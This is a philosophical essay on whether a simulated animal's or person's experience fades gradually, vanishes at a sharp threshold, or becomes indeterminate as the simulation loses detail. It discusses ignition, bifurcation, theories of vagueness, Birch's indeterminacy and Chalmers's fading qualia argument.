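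However, ignition is a threshold in how the brain handles a particular signal, while the threshold view of the fish requires a threshold in the simulation's fidelity. A fish capable of ignition might feel a strong shock but not a weak one. For ignition to explain why experience ends at the 60,000th merge, that merge would have to make ignition impossible. The merge could do so by breaking a loop of connections that ignition depends on, but the macaque model gives no reason to expect this at any particular level of detail.

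Schwitzgebel also doubts that ignition has to be all or nothing. Snails and octopuses spread their processing over several loosely connected centres, and an AI system could do the same. A signal might reach only some of these centres, producing a half-ignition that is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. He compares ignition in humans to a basketball shot, where there is rarely any doubt whether the ball went in. But he notes in his paper on borderline consciousness that even in humans, responses and brain activity sometimes fall between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns.

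It can also be indeterminate whether a system has a workspace. Suppose ten separate systems in the level 4 fish can use information about a shock, and merging gradually reduces them to two. Every signal might still ignite completely, but global workspace theory gives no exact number of systems that a workspace must serve. Integrated information theory does require a sharp boundary, as Schwitzgebel points out, but Φ is a property of the computer, so the boundary need not fall between one simulated fish and another.

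Abrupt switching is also easy to program. When the level 1 fish receives its first shock, the danger score of that square jumps from 0 to 1, and the programmer can let every other part of the program read it. Few people would take this abrupt, program-wide signal as evidence that the fish feels the shock. Training rewards the level 2 fish for moving realistically, which may or may not lead it to develop anything like a workspace.

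### An equation for sudden loss

Sebastián and Martínez apply the idea of bifurcation to experience in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024). They are responding to Chalmers, whose argument from gradual replacement depends partly on the claim that experience wouldn't suddenly disappear. They think philosophers too readily assume that an abrupt change in experience would need an abrupt change in whatever it depends on. Many systems spend most of their time at or near a stable state, and a tiny change in conditions can remove that state.

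Their example, which Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports and criticizes, is the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here H is how vivid a person's experience is, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain, on a scale that extends below zero. The equation says how fast vividness changes at a given level of L. Vividness stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. This always happens at H = 0. It also happens when

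L + H² − H⁴ = 0, which means that H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2

The plus sign gives a stable value, to which H returns after a small disturbance. This value is 1 when L is 0, 0.94 when L is −0.1, 0.85 when L is −0.2, and about 0.71 when L is −0.25. If L falls any further, the system "falls off a cliff", in Sebastián and Martínez's words. The number under the square root becomes negative, the non-zero solutions vanish, and H declines towards zero, the only resting value left.

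When L is between −0.25 and 0, the minus sign gives a tipping point. H moves to the higher stable value if it starts above this point and sinks towards zero if it starts below. Two identical brains could therefore differ in experience because of their histories. If L dropped below −0.25 for long enough and then rose back to −0.2, vividness wouldn't recover.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it did, H would still pass through every value between 0.71 and zero as it fell. The equation also doesn't show that the fall is fast, because a unit of time could be a millisecond or a month. H takes about 24 units to go from 0.71 to 0.1 when L is −0.26, and about 171 when L is −0.2501. The abrupt change is in whether a certain level of vividness is stable. Mogensen doesn't think stability is a magnitude, so he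 sees no conflict with Chalmers's observation that magnitudes depend continuously on one another. He also rejects the idea that experience exists only while H is stable, because any vividness above zero implies an experience.

Whether there is a jump depends on what one plots. Suppose someone builds many brains with different values of L, starts each with a vivid experience, and lets H settle. A graph of the settled values against L has a gap between 0.71 and zero. Within a single brain, however, H changes continuously over time. It also never reaches zero, because once it is small it shrinks by roughly the same proportion in each unit of time. If any vividness counts as experience, experience never ends. If experience requires a minimum vividness, the equation doesn't specify that minimum, which could be sharp or vague. A bifurcation can therefore explain how a small physical change causes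 a large loss of experience, but it doesn't rule out borderline cases.

Applying the equation to the fish requires deciding what L would count in a simulation. Levels 5 and 4 have the same number of neurons, so L could stay the same and the fish would lose no vividness. Between levels 4 and 3, if L counts the network's nodes, each merge would lower it, and vividness might decline slowly for 60,000 merges before collapsing. If L counts the neurons that the nodes stand for, merging doesn't change it, and the level 3 fish feels the shock as vividly as the level 4 fish. The level 2 and level 1 fish have no nodes that stand for the animal's neurons, so the equation can't be used for them.

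## Arguments that the boundary of experience is vague

Many philosophers think it would be strange if one particular merge ended a simulated fish's experience, just as it would be strange if losing one particular hair made a man bald. They can admit that borderline experience is hard to imagine and still believe in it, because the alternatives seem worse and because the physical processes on which experience seems to depend also have borderline cases.

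### Four possible answers

Schwitzgebel sets out four possible answers to the question of which things are conscious:

1. Nothing is conscious.
2. Everything is conscious.
3. Some things are conscious and others aren't, with a sharp line between them.
4. Some things are conscious and others aren't, with borderline cases in between.

One of these must be true, so anyone who rejects the first three has to accept the fourth. Schwitzgebel thinks most naturalists should accept it. By naturalists he means people who think experience consists in, or arises from, ordinary biological or functional processes.

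Panpsychism and eliminativism are hard to believe, but Schwitzgebel doesn't rest his case on that, because he thinks something contrary to common sense must be true about consciousness anyway. He argues instead that most people who accept either view still have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. A panpsychist who thinks every electron is conscious has to decide whether pairs of electrons are conscious too, and whether every scattered collection of particles in the universe is. If all of these are conscious, each particle in a person's body belongs to something like 10^(10^79) conscious systems. Most panpsychists would rather count only some collections, so they must say whether the line around those is sharp. Eliminativists deny that experience exists, but by "experience" they usually mean something immaterial or otherwise mysterious. Schwitzgebel asks them to consider whatever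 scientifically respectable property a felt pinch has and the unnoticed work of keeping one's balance lacks. Some systems have that property and others don't, so eliminativists face the same choice.

Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line by comparing consciousness to baldness. Leaving aside quantum superpositions, the electron in a hydrogen atom is either in its lowest orbital or not. Baldness, however, depends on the amount of hair, which comes in degrees, so there is no best place to draw the line. Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness is like baldness on nearly every naturalistic theory. On Daniel Dennett's theory of "fame in the brain", for example, a mental state is conscious if enough other processes, such as working memory and speech, can use its results. The theory doesn't specify how much fame is enough, among which processes, or for how long. Other theories require an animal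 to be able to learn that one event follows another after a delay, but don't specify how long a delay it must be able to bridge.

### Two ways to defend a sharp line

Defenders of a sharp boundary can reply that gradual causes sometimes have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes. Schwitzgebel points out that many of water's properties change together when it freezes, so that one can, for example, cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If experience switched on in the same way, memory, attention, planning and brain activity should all change with it, but they don't always do so when people fall asleep, wake up or go under an anaesthetic. Animals also don't fall into two groups, one with all the signs of consciousness and one with none.

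A defender of a sharp boundary who says that experience switches on while everything else stays nearly the same must accept that experience makes almost no difference to what an animal does, and that no report, behavioural test or brain scan could detect the switch. Even freezing takes time, so a transition with no intermediate stage would have to be sharper than the processes that produce it.

This argument is weaker for the simulated fish than for animals. All five fish reproduce the larva's behaviour because their programmers designed them to, so the absence of a sudden change in behaviour is no evidence against a sudden end to experience. Any change that accompanied such an end would have to be inside the program.

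Another defence of a sharp boundary is that the jump is very small. Having a single penny is sharply different from having no money, even though a penny buys little. Perhaps the simplest conscious creature likewise has only a tiny amount of experience. Schwitzgebel asks which creature that would be. A lizard has detailed vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. He thinks the same is true of ants and snails. The search for minimal experience therefore leads to something like a thermostat, and attributing experience to thermostats is close to panpsychism. The level 3 fish, which tracks a drifting scene and steers by it, seems too complicated to have so little experience.

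But this objection depends on measuring consciousness by how much an experience contains. If Lee is right to separate subjectivity from what an experience is like, a fish could have detailed vision but very little subjectivity, which would put it just above the boundary. The defender would still need to explain why subjectivity reaches exactly zero at one merge and not at the next.

Schwitzgebel concludes that borderline cases of experience probably occur somewhere, but he doesn't insist on any particular example. One candidate comes from experiments in which a picture appears briefly before another covers it. People usually see the first picture consciously if it lasts 200 milliseconds and usually don't if it lasts 30. At intermediate durations, they are often unsure whether anything appeared. Some of these pictures may produce borderline experiences, but people may instead definitely see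 some of them, definitely miss the others and not always know which.

### Applying the argument to simulated fish

Schwitzgebel can dismiss the idea that nothing is conscious because people obviously are, but no simulated fish is obviously conscious. To apply his argument to the series of fish, we have to assume that a detailed fish definitely feels the shock and that a crude one definitely doesn't. Someone who thinks experience requires living cells will reject the first assumption, and someone who thinks the level 1 fish feels something when it adds one to a danger score will reject the second, so neither has to accept that some fish are borderline cases.

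The argument also needs a series of tiny steps from one end to the other, which evolution provides for animals. Birch (2022) notes in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* that the layered cortex of mammals must have evolved through stages that were neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. He thinks this gradual history explains why scientific theories of consciousness use vague concepts.

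Programmers don't have to simplify a simulation gradually. The 99,000 merges between levels 4 and 3 are small steps, but between levels 3 and 2 the programmer throws away a network of populations and trains a new one from scratch. If the level 3 fish feels the shock and the level 2 fish doesn't, no fish in the series need be a borderline case. This wouldn't make the boundary sharp, though, because vagueness depends on whether someone could build the intermediate fish. A room that contains one bald man and one man with thick hair has no borderline cases, but "bald" is still vague.

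A programmer could try to avoid a jump in the series by running both networks and having the fish's body follow a weighted average of their commands, gradually moving the weight from the population network to the trained one. Control of the fish's movements would then shift smoothly, but the population network would run as before until the programmer switched it off. If experience depends on what happens inside that network, the series would still have a jump.

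A better method is to weaken the network's connections gradually. The programmer could scale them all by a single number, as in Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model, and lower that number from 1 to 0. Even then, the neurons might not respond smoothly. With a steady current *I*, the voltage of a level 4 neuron settles at u_rest + R·I. Suppose this is 20 millivolts above rest and the neuron fires at 15 millivolts above rest. If the current falls below three quarters of its original strength, the neuron stops firing. If different neurons stop at different points, the network's activity may fade gradually, but if the neurons depend on exciting one another to keep firing, it may collapse all at once. So small changes to a program don't guarantee small changes in what it does, and Schwitzgebel's argument applies only where both are small.

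Simulations could make borderline cases more common than evolution has. Birch expects few living species to be borderline, because theories of consciousness aim to find natural kinds, and most animals would fall clearly inside or outside them. He calls the resulting vagueness mild. But most of the intermediate animals are extinct, whereas a programmer who wants to save computing time could simulate a fish at any level of detail and run a million copies of it.

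### If the concept is sharp

Antony's *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) argues that if our current concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then the common versions of the identity theory, functionalism and dualism are false. The identity theory holds that experiences are physical states of the brain, and functionalism holds that they are states with a certain functional role. The dualists Antony has in mind think that experience is something extra that accompanies complex physical or functional states.

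If the concept of consciousness is sharp and correct, then consciousness is plausibly not identical to any property that has borderline cases. In the case of global workspace theory, if being conscious were the same thing as having a workspace, any borderline case of having a workspace would also be a borderline case of being conscious. But if the concept is sharp and correct, there are no borderline cases of being conscious, so being conscious must be something else.

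A dualist doesn't identify experience with workspaces but still needs laws that link the two and leave no borderline cases. The philosopher Philip Goff, in *Orthodox property dualism + the linguistic theory of vagueness = panpsychism*, argues that such laws would have to be so precise that slightly adjusting one fundamental particle could decide whether a large object was conscious. He finds this deeply implausible. He concludes that a dualist who believes in experience and thinks vagueness comes from language should accept that all large objects are conscious, which is the second of Schwitzgebel's four answers.

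The conditional can be used against functionalists only if the concept is correct as well as sharp. Antony later argued in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* that the concept is sharp. A functionalist can agree but reply that the concept is mistaken, as many people's concept of life once was. Perkins argues in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception* that physicalists can easily allow for borderline consciousness, but that strong versions of dualism can't. If he is right, finding a borderline case would count against those versions.

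### What a borderline case is

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a statement to be vague. Suppose we can measure fidelity on a single scale from 0 to 100 per cent of full detail, that nothing about experience, or about how people use the word "conscious", rules out a cut-off anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and that every cut-off in this range is equally good. A fish simulated at 30 per cent is then definitely not conscious, and one at 70 per cent definitely is. Different accounts of vagueness give different descriptions of a fish simulated at 50 per cent.

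According to epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends, the word "conscious" has an exact cut-off, but nobody can know where it is. A simulation with 50 per cent of the organism's detail is conscious if the cut-off is at 47 per cent, but not if it is at 53. Someone who considers every value between 40 and 60 per cent equally likely should have a credence of 0.5 that the simulation is conscious, but this credence reflects only their ignorance of where the cut-off is.

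Supervaluationism holds that a statement is true if it is true on every admissible cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false. The statement that the 50 per cent simulation is conscious is true if we put the cut-off at 45 and false if we put it at 55, so it is neither. But it is true that the simulation is either conscious or not conscious, because this holds wherever we put the cut-off. For the same reason, it is true that a simulation at 55 per cent is conscious if one at 50 is. It is even true that some exact percentage separates the conscious simulations from the others, although it is not true of any particular percentage that it does so.

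Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. One version, which Mogensen uses in his reply to Chalmers, takes the degree to be the share of admissible cut-offs on which a statement is true. For a fidelity of *f* per cent between 40 and 60, the degree to which it is true that the simulation is conscious is

T(f) = (f − 40)/20

If truth comes in degrees, the claim that a simulation is conscious might be true to degree 0.5 when the simulation has 50 per cent of the organism's detail. This doesn't mean that the simulation has half as much pain as a conscious one, or that there is a 50 per cent chance that it has any. Someone who knew every physical fact and every rule for using the word "conscious" would still assign the claim 0.5. On epistemicism, which holds that the boundary is sharp but unknown to us, that person would know whether the simulation was conscious.

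Here is what each account implies about whether simulations at various fidelities are conscious, supposing for epistemicism that the hidden cut-off is at 47:

| Fidelity | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degrees of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | false | false | 0 |
| 45% | false | neither | 0.25 |
| 50% | true | neither | 0.5 |
| 55% | true | neither | 0.75 |
| 70% | true | true | 1 |

All three views have problems. Epistemicists have to believe that something makes 47 per cent the cut-off rather than 48, even though nobody could find out what. Supervaluationists avoid that line but seem to need two others, one at 40, where simulations stop being definitely unconscious, and one at 60, where they start being definitely conscious. They can say that these limits are vague too, but then the limits of that vagueness raise the same problem. Theories that use degrees of truth also face this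 problem, and some face another. If "A and B" is as true as the less true of its parts, then it is half true that the 50 per cent simulation is both conscious and not conscious, which sounds simply false. Counting the cut-offs that make a statement true avoids this, because no cut-off makes both parts true.

Epistemicism is formally a threshold view, but it differs from the threshold views that compare experience to freezing water. An epistemicist thinks that "bald" and "green" also have exact cut-offs, and so would not take a cut-off at 47 per cent as evidence that anything remarkable happens there. Schwitzgebel admits that some of his arguments may not apply easily to epistemicism. He suggests that epistemicists ask whether "conscious" is more like "green" or "being in the lowest orbital", and argues that it is more like "green".

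Ordinary attitudes favour borderline experience less strongly than the comparison with baldness suggests. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, observes that people expect science to find out whether octopuses are conscious, but nobody expects it to discover how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. Chin calls octopuses, frogs and fish borderline conscious because we hesitate to say whether they are conscious even when we consider their brains and behaviour, but that hesitation is compatible with all three accounts.

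### Two properties and one word

It may be indefinite what a simulation needs to have experiences, as well as how much of it. David Papineau, whose argument Birch develops, compares "conscious" with a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Suppose traders bring a petroleum product that looks and works just like whale oil. The word applies to the new product if it referred to anything with the right look and use, but not if it referred to a substance from whales. Papineau thinks there may be no fact about which it meant, because until then nobody had needed to choose.

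Birch's target is type-B materialism, the view that experience is physical but that nobody could work this out just by reasoning from the physical facts. Type-B materialists say this is because we have a special way of thinking about our own experiences, which is unconnected with our ways of thinking about brains. On this view, most things we are inclined to believe about experience are false, such as that it is private, indescribable and impossible to explain physically.

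Type-B materialists therefore have trouble explaining what "conscious" refers to. The concept of a platypus picks out platypuses partly because people have true beliefs about them, but according to Birch, type-B materialists have rejected too many ordinary beliefs about experience to rely on the rest. They can't defer to experts either, because we are supposed to understand the word by reflecting on our own experiences. They can only say that "conscious" refers to whatever physical property our experiences have in common and our unconscious processes lack.

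The word "conscious" could refer to at least two properties. One is a high-level functional property, which Birch calls F, such as having information enter a global workspace. The other, N, is the neural mechanism that produces F in people, which may involve particular cells in the cortex. In people, F and N always occur together, so when we notice our own experiences we are responding to both. Birds, fish and insects might have F, but they lack a mammalian cortex and so probably lack N. If nothing makes "conscious" refer to F rather than N, there is no fact about whether such animals are conscious. Birch calls this radical indeterminacy because it would affect most of the animal kingdom, not just a few species near a boundary.

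On this view, it is already indefinite whether a living zebrafish larva is conscious, and any simulation of it will be at least as indefinite. The effect on the required level of detail is clearer in the simulated mouse cortex. Suppose that as the simulation is made coarser, N, understood as a pattern of activity in particular kinds of cell, is lost somewhere between 90 and 80 per cent fidelity, while F is lost somewhere between 30 and 20. A simulation at 50 per cent is then definitely conscious if "conscious" means F, and definitely not conscious if it means N. Because the word doesn't definitely mean either, there is no answer to whether the simulation is conscious, even though 50 per cent is far from the boundary on both meanings.

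The indefinite zone now stretches from 20 to 90 per cent, whereas either meaning alone would leave a zone only ten points wide. If we count cut-offs evenly, the statement that the simulation is conscious is true to degree 0.5 from 30 to 80 per cent, so adding detail within that range makes no difference to how true it is. The figure of 0.5 is rather arbitrary, because there is no obvious reason to count F and N equally. If N requires actual neurons, no simulation meets it, so it becomes indefinite whether a model of neural populations is enough for consciousness or whether even a perfect copy in a computer would fall short.

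Carruthers raises a version of the problem that doesn't involve neurons. He asks whether "conscious" refers to having any kind of global workspace or to having one with the specific architecture of the human workspace. Both are functional properties, and they differ only in how much detail they specify. A functionalist who has decided that biochemistry doesn't matter could therefore still be unsure which simulated fish count as conscious.

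### Replies to Birch

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes that "conscious" refers to the property that explains why predictions based on the idea of consciousness succeed. For example, someone who consciously sees a face is likely to remember it, but someone who sees it unconsciously probably won't. Birch replies that F and N explain the success of such predictions equally well. A psychologist can say how information in the workspace reaches memory, a neuroscientist can describe the cells that carry it there, and the two explanations support each other. To separate F from N, we would need successful predictions about the experiences of creatures that lack N, such as insects. But we could count those predictions as successful only if we had already decided that the creatures were conscious.

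Birch thinks Shea's proposal may work better against Carruthers's version. Some description of the workspace will include just enough detail to explain the links between experience, memory and imagination. If so, someone who already believes that only functional organization matters may have a principled way to choose the level of detail. On that view, a simulation that omits anything finer would lose nothing relevant to experience. The boundary at that level could still be vague in the ordinary way.

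Other critics reject the claim that the reference is indefinite. In *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), Antony finds several problems with Papineau's argument and concludes that it fails. Schwitzgebel thinks conscious experiences share an obvious property that we can pick out by considering examples, so he sees little room for doubt about which kind of property the word refers to. This helps only if the examples point to a single property, but Birch argues that F and N can't be separated in people. Schwitzgebel adds that his own argument doesn't depend on whether there is a single property, because if there are several candidates, each probably has borderline cases.

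Birch acknowledges that dualists and panpsychists mostly avoid the problem, because they accept the ordinary beliefs about experience that type-B materialists reject, and these beliefs can help determine what the word "experience" refers to. However, dualists and panpsychists have the harder task of showing that anything fits these beliefs.

Chin accepts that scientists may find several overlapping kinds in their samples of conscious creatures, and proposes that they choose among them. Biologists already use different definitions of a species for different purposes, and Chin argues that consciousness researchers could do the same, provided that evidence constrains their choices. Chalmers objects to this sort of proposal on the grounds that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a mouse, and no definition can change that. His objection depends on there being a fact of the matter,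 which Papineau and Birch doubt. But even if they are right, a definition's usefulness to one group of researchers is no reason to care more about the simulations it includes.

Whether the boundary of experience is vague seems to matter because many people base moral status on experience. Birch argues that if an animal consciously feels its interests being helped or harmed, those interests deserve higher priority than the interests of a similar creature that feels nothing. If it is indefinite whether the animal feels anything, it is also indefinite whether its interests deserve that priority. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), takes this as a reason to doubt that experience has special moral importance. According to a forum summary of the paper, he thinks moral status must be definite, so an indefinite property is a poor basis for it.

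Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies that physicalists need to accept only limited indeterminacy, and that this fits well with basing moral status on sentience. The reply is plausible if the only indefinite cases lie close to a boundary, like the simulations between 40 and 60 per cent. It is much less reassuring if Birch is right about F and N, because then most simulations anyone is likely to build could be indefinite.

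## Replacing a brain piece by piece, and why removing detail is different

If Birch is right about how much is indefinite, there may be no answer to whether most simulated animals feel anything. Chalmers thinks there is an answer for a copy that works exactly as the original does, and he defends this view with his fading qualia argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. The argument is about replacing neurons with silicon chips, not about losing detail. Still, someone who accepts that a brain could keep its experience as its neurons are replaced one at a time may think that a simulated fish could keep its experience as it gradually loses detail.

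### One neuron at a time

Chalmers argues that the right organization is enough for experience, and he begins by supposing the opposite in order to refute it. There could then be a robot, which he calls Robot, that has silicon chips where a person has neurons, with the same causal pattern among them, and that feels nothing. Suppose the person is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, with a throbbing headache. Robot, in the same situation, says the same things about the uniforms and the headache but experiences neither.

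A series of imagined operations leads from the person to Robot. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that does exactly the same job. Tiny transducers turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes the response, and other devices turn the result back into signals that the next neurons can receive. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can communicate digitally without transducers between them. The operations continue until no neurons are left. If other cells, such as the glia that surround neurons, turn out to matter, the surgeon replaces those as well. At every stage the brain works as it did before, so the patient says and does exactly what the person would have.

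The person has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so either experience vanishes suddenly at some point in the series or it fades.

If experience vanishes suddenly, the surgeon could switch one neuron for its chip and back, and make a whole field of experience blink off and on. Chalmers thinks this would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any we know of, and that placing it at any particular point, such as half the neurons or a quarter, would be arbitrary. The surgeon could even replace a neuron part by part, until exchanging a few molecules ended the experience. Mogensen notes one weakness in the point about blinking, since some evidence suggests that ordinary experience consists of separate frames, with gaps that nobody notices because nobody is conscious during them.

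If experience fades, a patient halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has some experience but much less than the original person. Perhaps the uniforms look tepid pink to him, the roar of the crowd is a distant rumble, and the headache is the mildest twinge. But Joe still exclaims at the bright colours and complains about the noise. If judging is a matter of how a brain functions, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. He is therefore wrong about everything he is experiencing, even though he is conscious, rational and paying attention. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences correctly unless they are distracted or irrational. He is less troubled by Robot's false reports, because if Robot feels nothing, there is in a sense no one there who could be mistaken.

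He concludes that experience neither vanishes nor fades, and that Joe and Robot feel just what the original person felt. He accepts that fading qualia involve no contradiction, and argues only that they are a much less plausible view of how nature works than the alternative.

Chalmers extends the argument to a case where the surgeon replaces each neuron with a tiny person who passes on the right signals. These people could then gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single clerk did all the work. Chalmers thinks the experience would survive as long as the marks on paper kept the same causal organization, although it wouldn't be the clerk's experience. This is his closest case to a simulated animal, because a computer that updates a table of neurons one entry at a time is more like the clerk than like a skull full of chips.

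### Searle's patient and the heap of sand

John Searle imagined a similar operation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), but with a more frightening outcome. As the chips go in, the patient notices her experience shrinking, but she has lost control of her behaviour. When the doctors hold up a red object, she wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind," but hears her own voice tell them that she sees a red object. Her beliefs about her experience are correct, but they have no effect on what she says.

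Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce these beliefs. Her remaining neurons behave as they would have without the operation, when they would have supported ordinary thoughts about what was in front of her, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are producing the panic. Her thoughts would have to change from calm to horror without any change in how the parts of her brain affect one another. Someone who believes in an immaterial mind could accept this, but few others could. The reply works only if the chips preserve the brain's organization exactly.

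Some blind people with brain damage sincerely insist that they can see, a condition called Anton syndrome, so people can be seriously wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe is as sensible as anybody else. Mogensen thinks Chalmers still needs to explain why Joe's mistake is so much harder to believe than theirs.

People often remember the argument in a simpler form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) discusses it as a challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind and presents it as an induction: replacing one neuron makes a negligible change, so experience stays the same, and we can repeat the step until no neurons are left. This resembles the argument that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers denies that his argument works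 this way. Heap arguments leave out the unclear cases in the middle, but he accepts that experience could in principle pass through a continuum of intermediate cases. He rules those cases out for a separate reason, which is that Joe would be so badly mistaken.

The inductive version would lead to an implausible conclusion about simulated fish. If a negligible change never alters experience, then the level 3 fish feels what the level 4 fish feels, because each of the 99,000 merges between them is negligible. Another 999 merges would leave a fish with a single node, and by the same reasoning it would feel the same shock. Chalmers's version avoids this conclusion because it depends on what the beings in the intermediate cases say and judge about their experience.

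### An indefinite claim to a vivid experience

Mogensen tries to show that someone who thinks experience requires a biological brain can avoid concluding that experience either disappears suddenly or fades during the replacement. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, much as water is liquid H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As the surgeon replaces neurons with chips, the pattern stays the same, but whether it is a pattern of brain activity becomes less and less clear, because it is vague how much of a brain can be silicon.

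Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage, it is indefinite whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, halfway through the operations, it is indefinite whether Joe has the original, vivid experience of the game, with its bright red and throbbing headache. He definitely has no other experience, such as seeing tepid pink or feeling a twinge.

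Suppose, for example, that a network definitely counts as a brain if at least 70 per cent of its active parts are neurons and definitely doesn't if fewer than 30 per cent are, and that all the cut-offs in between are equally good. If truth comes in degrees, the claim that the patient has a throbbing headache is true to degree 0.75 when 60 per cent of the parts are neurons and to degree 0.25 when 40 per cent are, even though the headache throbs just as hard in both cases.

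Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen doesn't think this should worry anyone, because we generalize from familiar cases when we say that conscious beings judge their experiences correctly, and nobody has an uncontroversial case of indefinite consciousness to generalize from. People who already doubt that Robot is conscious also don't find it absurd for Robot to insist that it is.

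This answer doesn't work for epistemicists. If "brain" has an exact boundary, there is some neuron whose replacement means the patient no longer has a brain, and so ends a vivid experience all at once. Mogensen offers them another analogy. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly in pencil, pressing more lightly each time, until no writing appears on the page. The sentences get fainter, but each describes equally bright socks until the marks are too faint to be a sentence. Similarly, whatever carries an experience's content could wear away while the content, what the experience represents, stays the same until the end.

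If so, it is not surprising that Joe notices nothing. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. Mogensen infers that we mostly learn about our experiences through what they represent, and Joe's experience represents the same bright uniforms as before. The analogy makes a sudden loss of vivid experience easier to understand, but it suits colours better than pain. It is much less clear that a headache represents its own badness, and Block has argued that bodily sensations are an obstacle to the view that experience is just representation. This is a problem for applying the analogy to a fish that receives a shock.

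The order of the operations also matters. If the surgeon first replaces only the neurons that handle vision, Joe might seem to hear the crowd but see nothing, while insisting that he sees the uniforms. Chalmers finds this kind of massive error implausible. To avoid it, Mogensen assumes that conscious brain activity is holistic, so the activity responsible for hearing or pain is conscious only as part of a pattern that combines information from across the brain. On this view, Joe can't lose his visual experience and keep the rest. He has the whole original experience or none of it, or it is indefinite whether he has it. A person with damage to the visual cortex can lose only her vision because the pattern across her brain no longer contains visual information, whereas the pattern across Joe's neurons and chips still does.

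Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a form of it, and it would help explain why a person's sights, sounds and pains all seem to belong to one experience. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks loops of activity confined to the back of the brain are enough for visual experience, which counts against holism. But information in those loops may not reach the processes people use to report their experiences, so if Lamme is right, people could be wrong about their experiences more often than Chalmers supposes. Mogensen therefore thinks the fading qualia argument faces a serious problem whether or not holism is true, although he allows that someone might find a reason to reject holism that leaves introspection reliable.

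### Whether to believe Joe

The philosopher Ned Block objects to the argument in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). Chalmers says that Joe has no functional pathology, meaning that nothing in him is malfunctioning. Block thinks it is more natural to say that something is. If Joe's experience has faded, the processes he uses to introspect are completely failing to track what he feels. Chalmers's evidence that they work properly is that they function just as the original person's did. Block replies that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether working properly depends only on functional organization. Two thermometers can show the same reading, yet one can be wrong because it is in a room with a different temperature.

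Mogensen agrees that the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. But he thinks something bizarre is happening to Joe, and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel asks whether the argument could persuade its intended audience, people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. They don't trust Robot when it says it sees vivid reds. A patient with a single remaining neuron says the same thing and is almost identical to Robot, so they shouldn't trust that patient either. They also have no obvious reason to start trusting the patients at any particular point earlier in the series. They could extend their trust in ordinary people forwards along the series or their distrust of Robot backwards, and the argument gives them no reason to prefer either.

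Joe's error would also have a simple explanation. Schwitzgebel imagines, in a deliberately simplified model, that introspection works by sending queries to other parts of the brain, such as asking the visual areas whether there is an experience of red. If chips have replaced those areas, they send back the same answer the neurons would have sent, whether or not there is any experience there. Similarly, someone who looks at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green will think the tree is green, even with good eyesight.

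Schwitzgebel uses the same analogy against Chalmers's companion argument, which concerns "dancing qualia". Here the surgeon installs a silicon backup for a small part of the brain, no more than a tenth of it, and a switch that transfers control between the two. If silicon produced blue experiences where neurons produced red ones, an apple would seem to turn from red to blue and back as the surgeon flipped the switch, yet the patient, staring straight at it, would notice nothing. In 1995 Chalmers found this even harder to accept than fading, though according to Mogensen he now thinks the fading argument is better. If Schwitzgebel is right, we should expect the patient not to notice, because the switch leaves every signal to the rest of the brain unchanged.

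These objections don't show that chips would lack experience, and Schwitzgebel leans towards Chalmers's conclusion. He thinks many alien species with sophisticated behaviour probably exist, built in radically different ways, and that we would have to be very lucky to be among the few made of material that can support experience. Treating the person, Joe and Robot alike is also simpler, which is some reason to do so, but a much weaker one than the absurdity Chalmers claims to find in Joe.

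### Three ways of removing detail

Chalmers's surgeon changes the brain's material but keeps its organization. A programmer who removes detail from a simulated brain usually keeps the same kind of computer but changes the causal relations among the simulation's parts. Whether Chalmers's argument still applies depends on which relations change. Because the argument relies on what people say about their experiences, it is easiest to start with a simulated human watching a simulated basketball game, and to assume that the most detailed version of her is conscious.

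Sometimes the programmer can remove detail without changing how the parts of the simulation affect one another. Suppose each of the spectator's neurons is a level 5 model with hundreds of compartments, and the programmer finds a short formula that produces the same spikes at the same times for every possible input. Replacing the models with formulas one at a time is like replacing neurons with chips. Chalmers's chips already leave out detail in this way, because they have to match a neuron's inputs and outputs but not its internal biochemistry. If his argument works, the spectator's experience survives the replacement.

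Merging neurons can also be harmless in this way. Suppose 100 neurons act on the same targets with equal strength, and their next average firing rate depends only on their present average and their inputs. The rest of the brain is then unaffected by which of the 100 are firing, so replacing them with one node that carries the average preserves their effect on other neurons and on behaviour. Mogensen notes that replacements coarser than a single neuron might preserve a system's behavioural capacities, which is all that Chalmers's definition of a fine enough grain requires.

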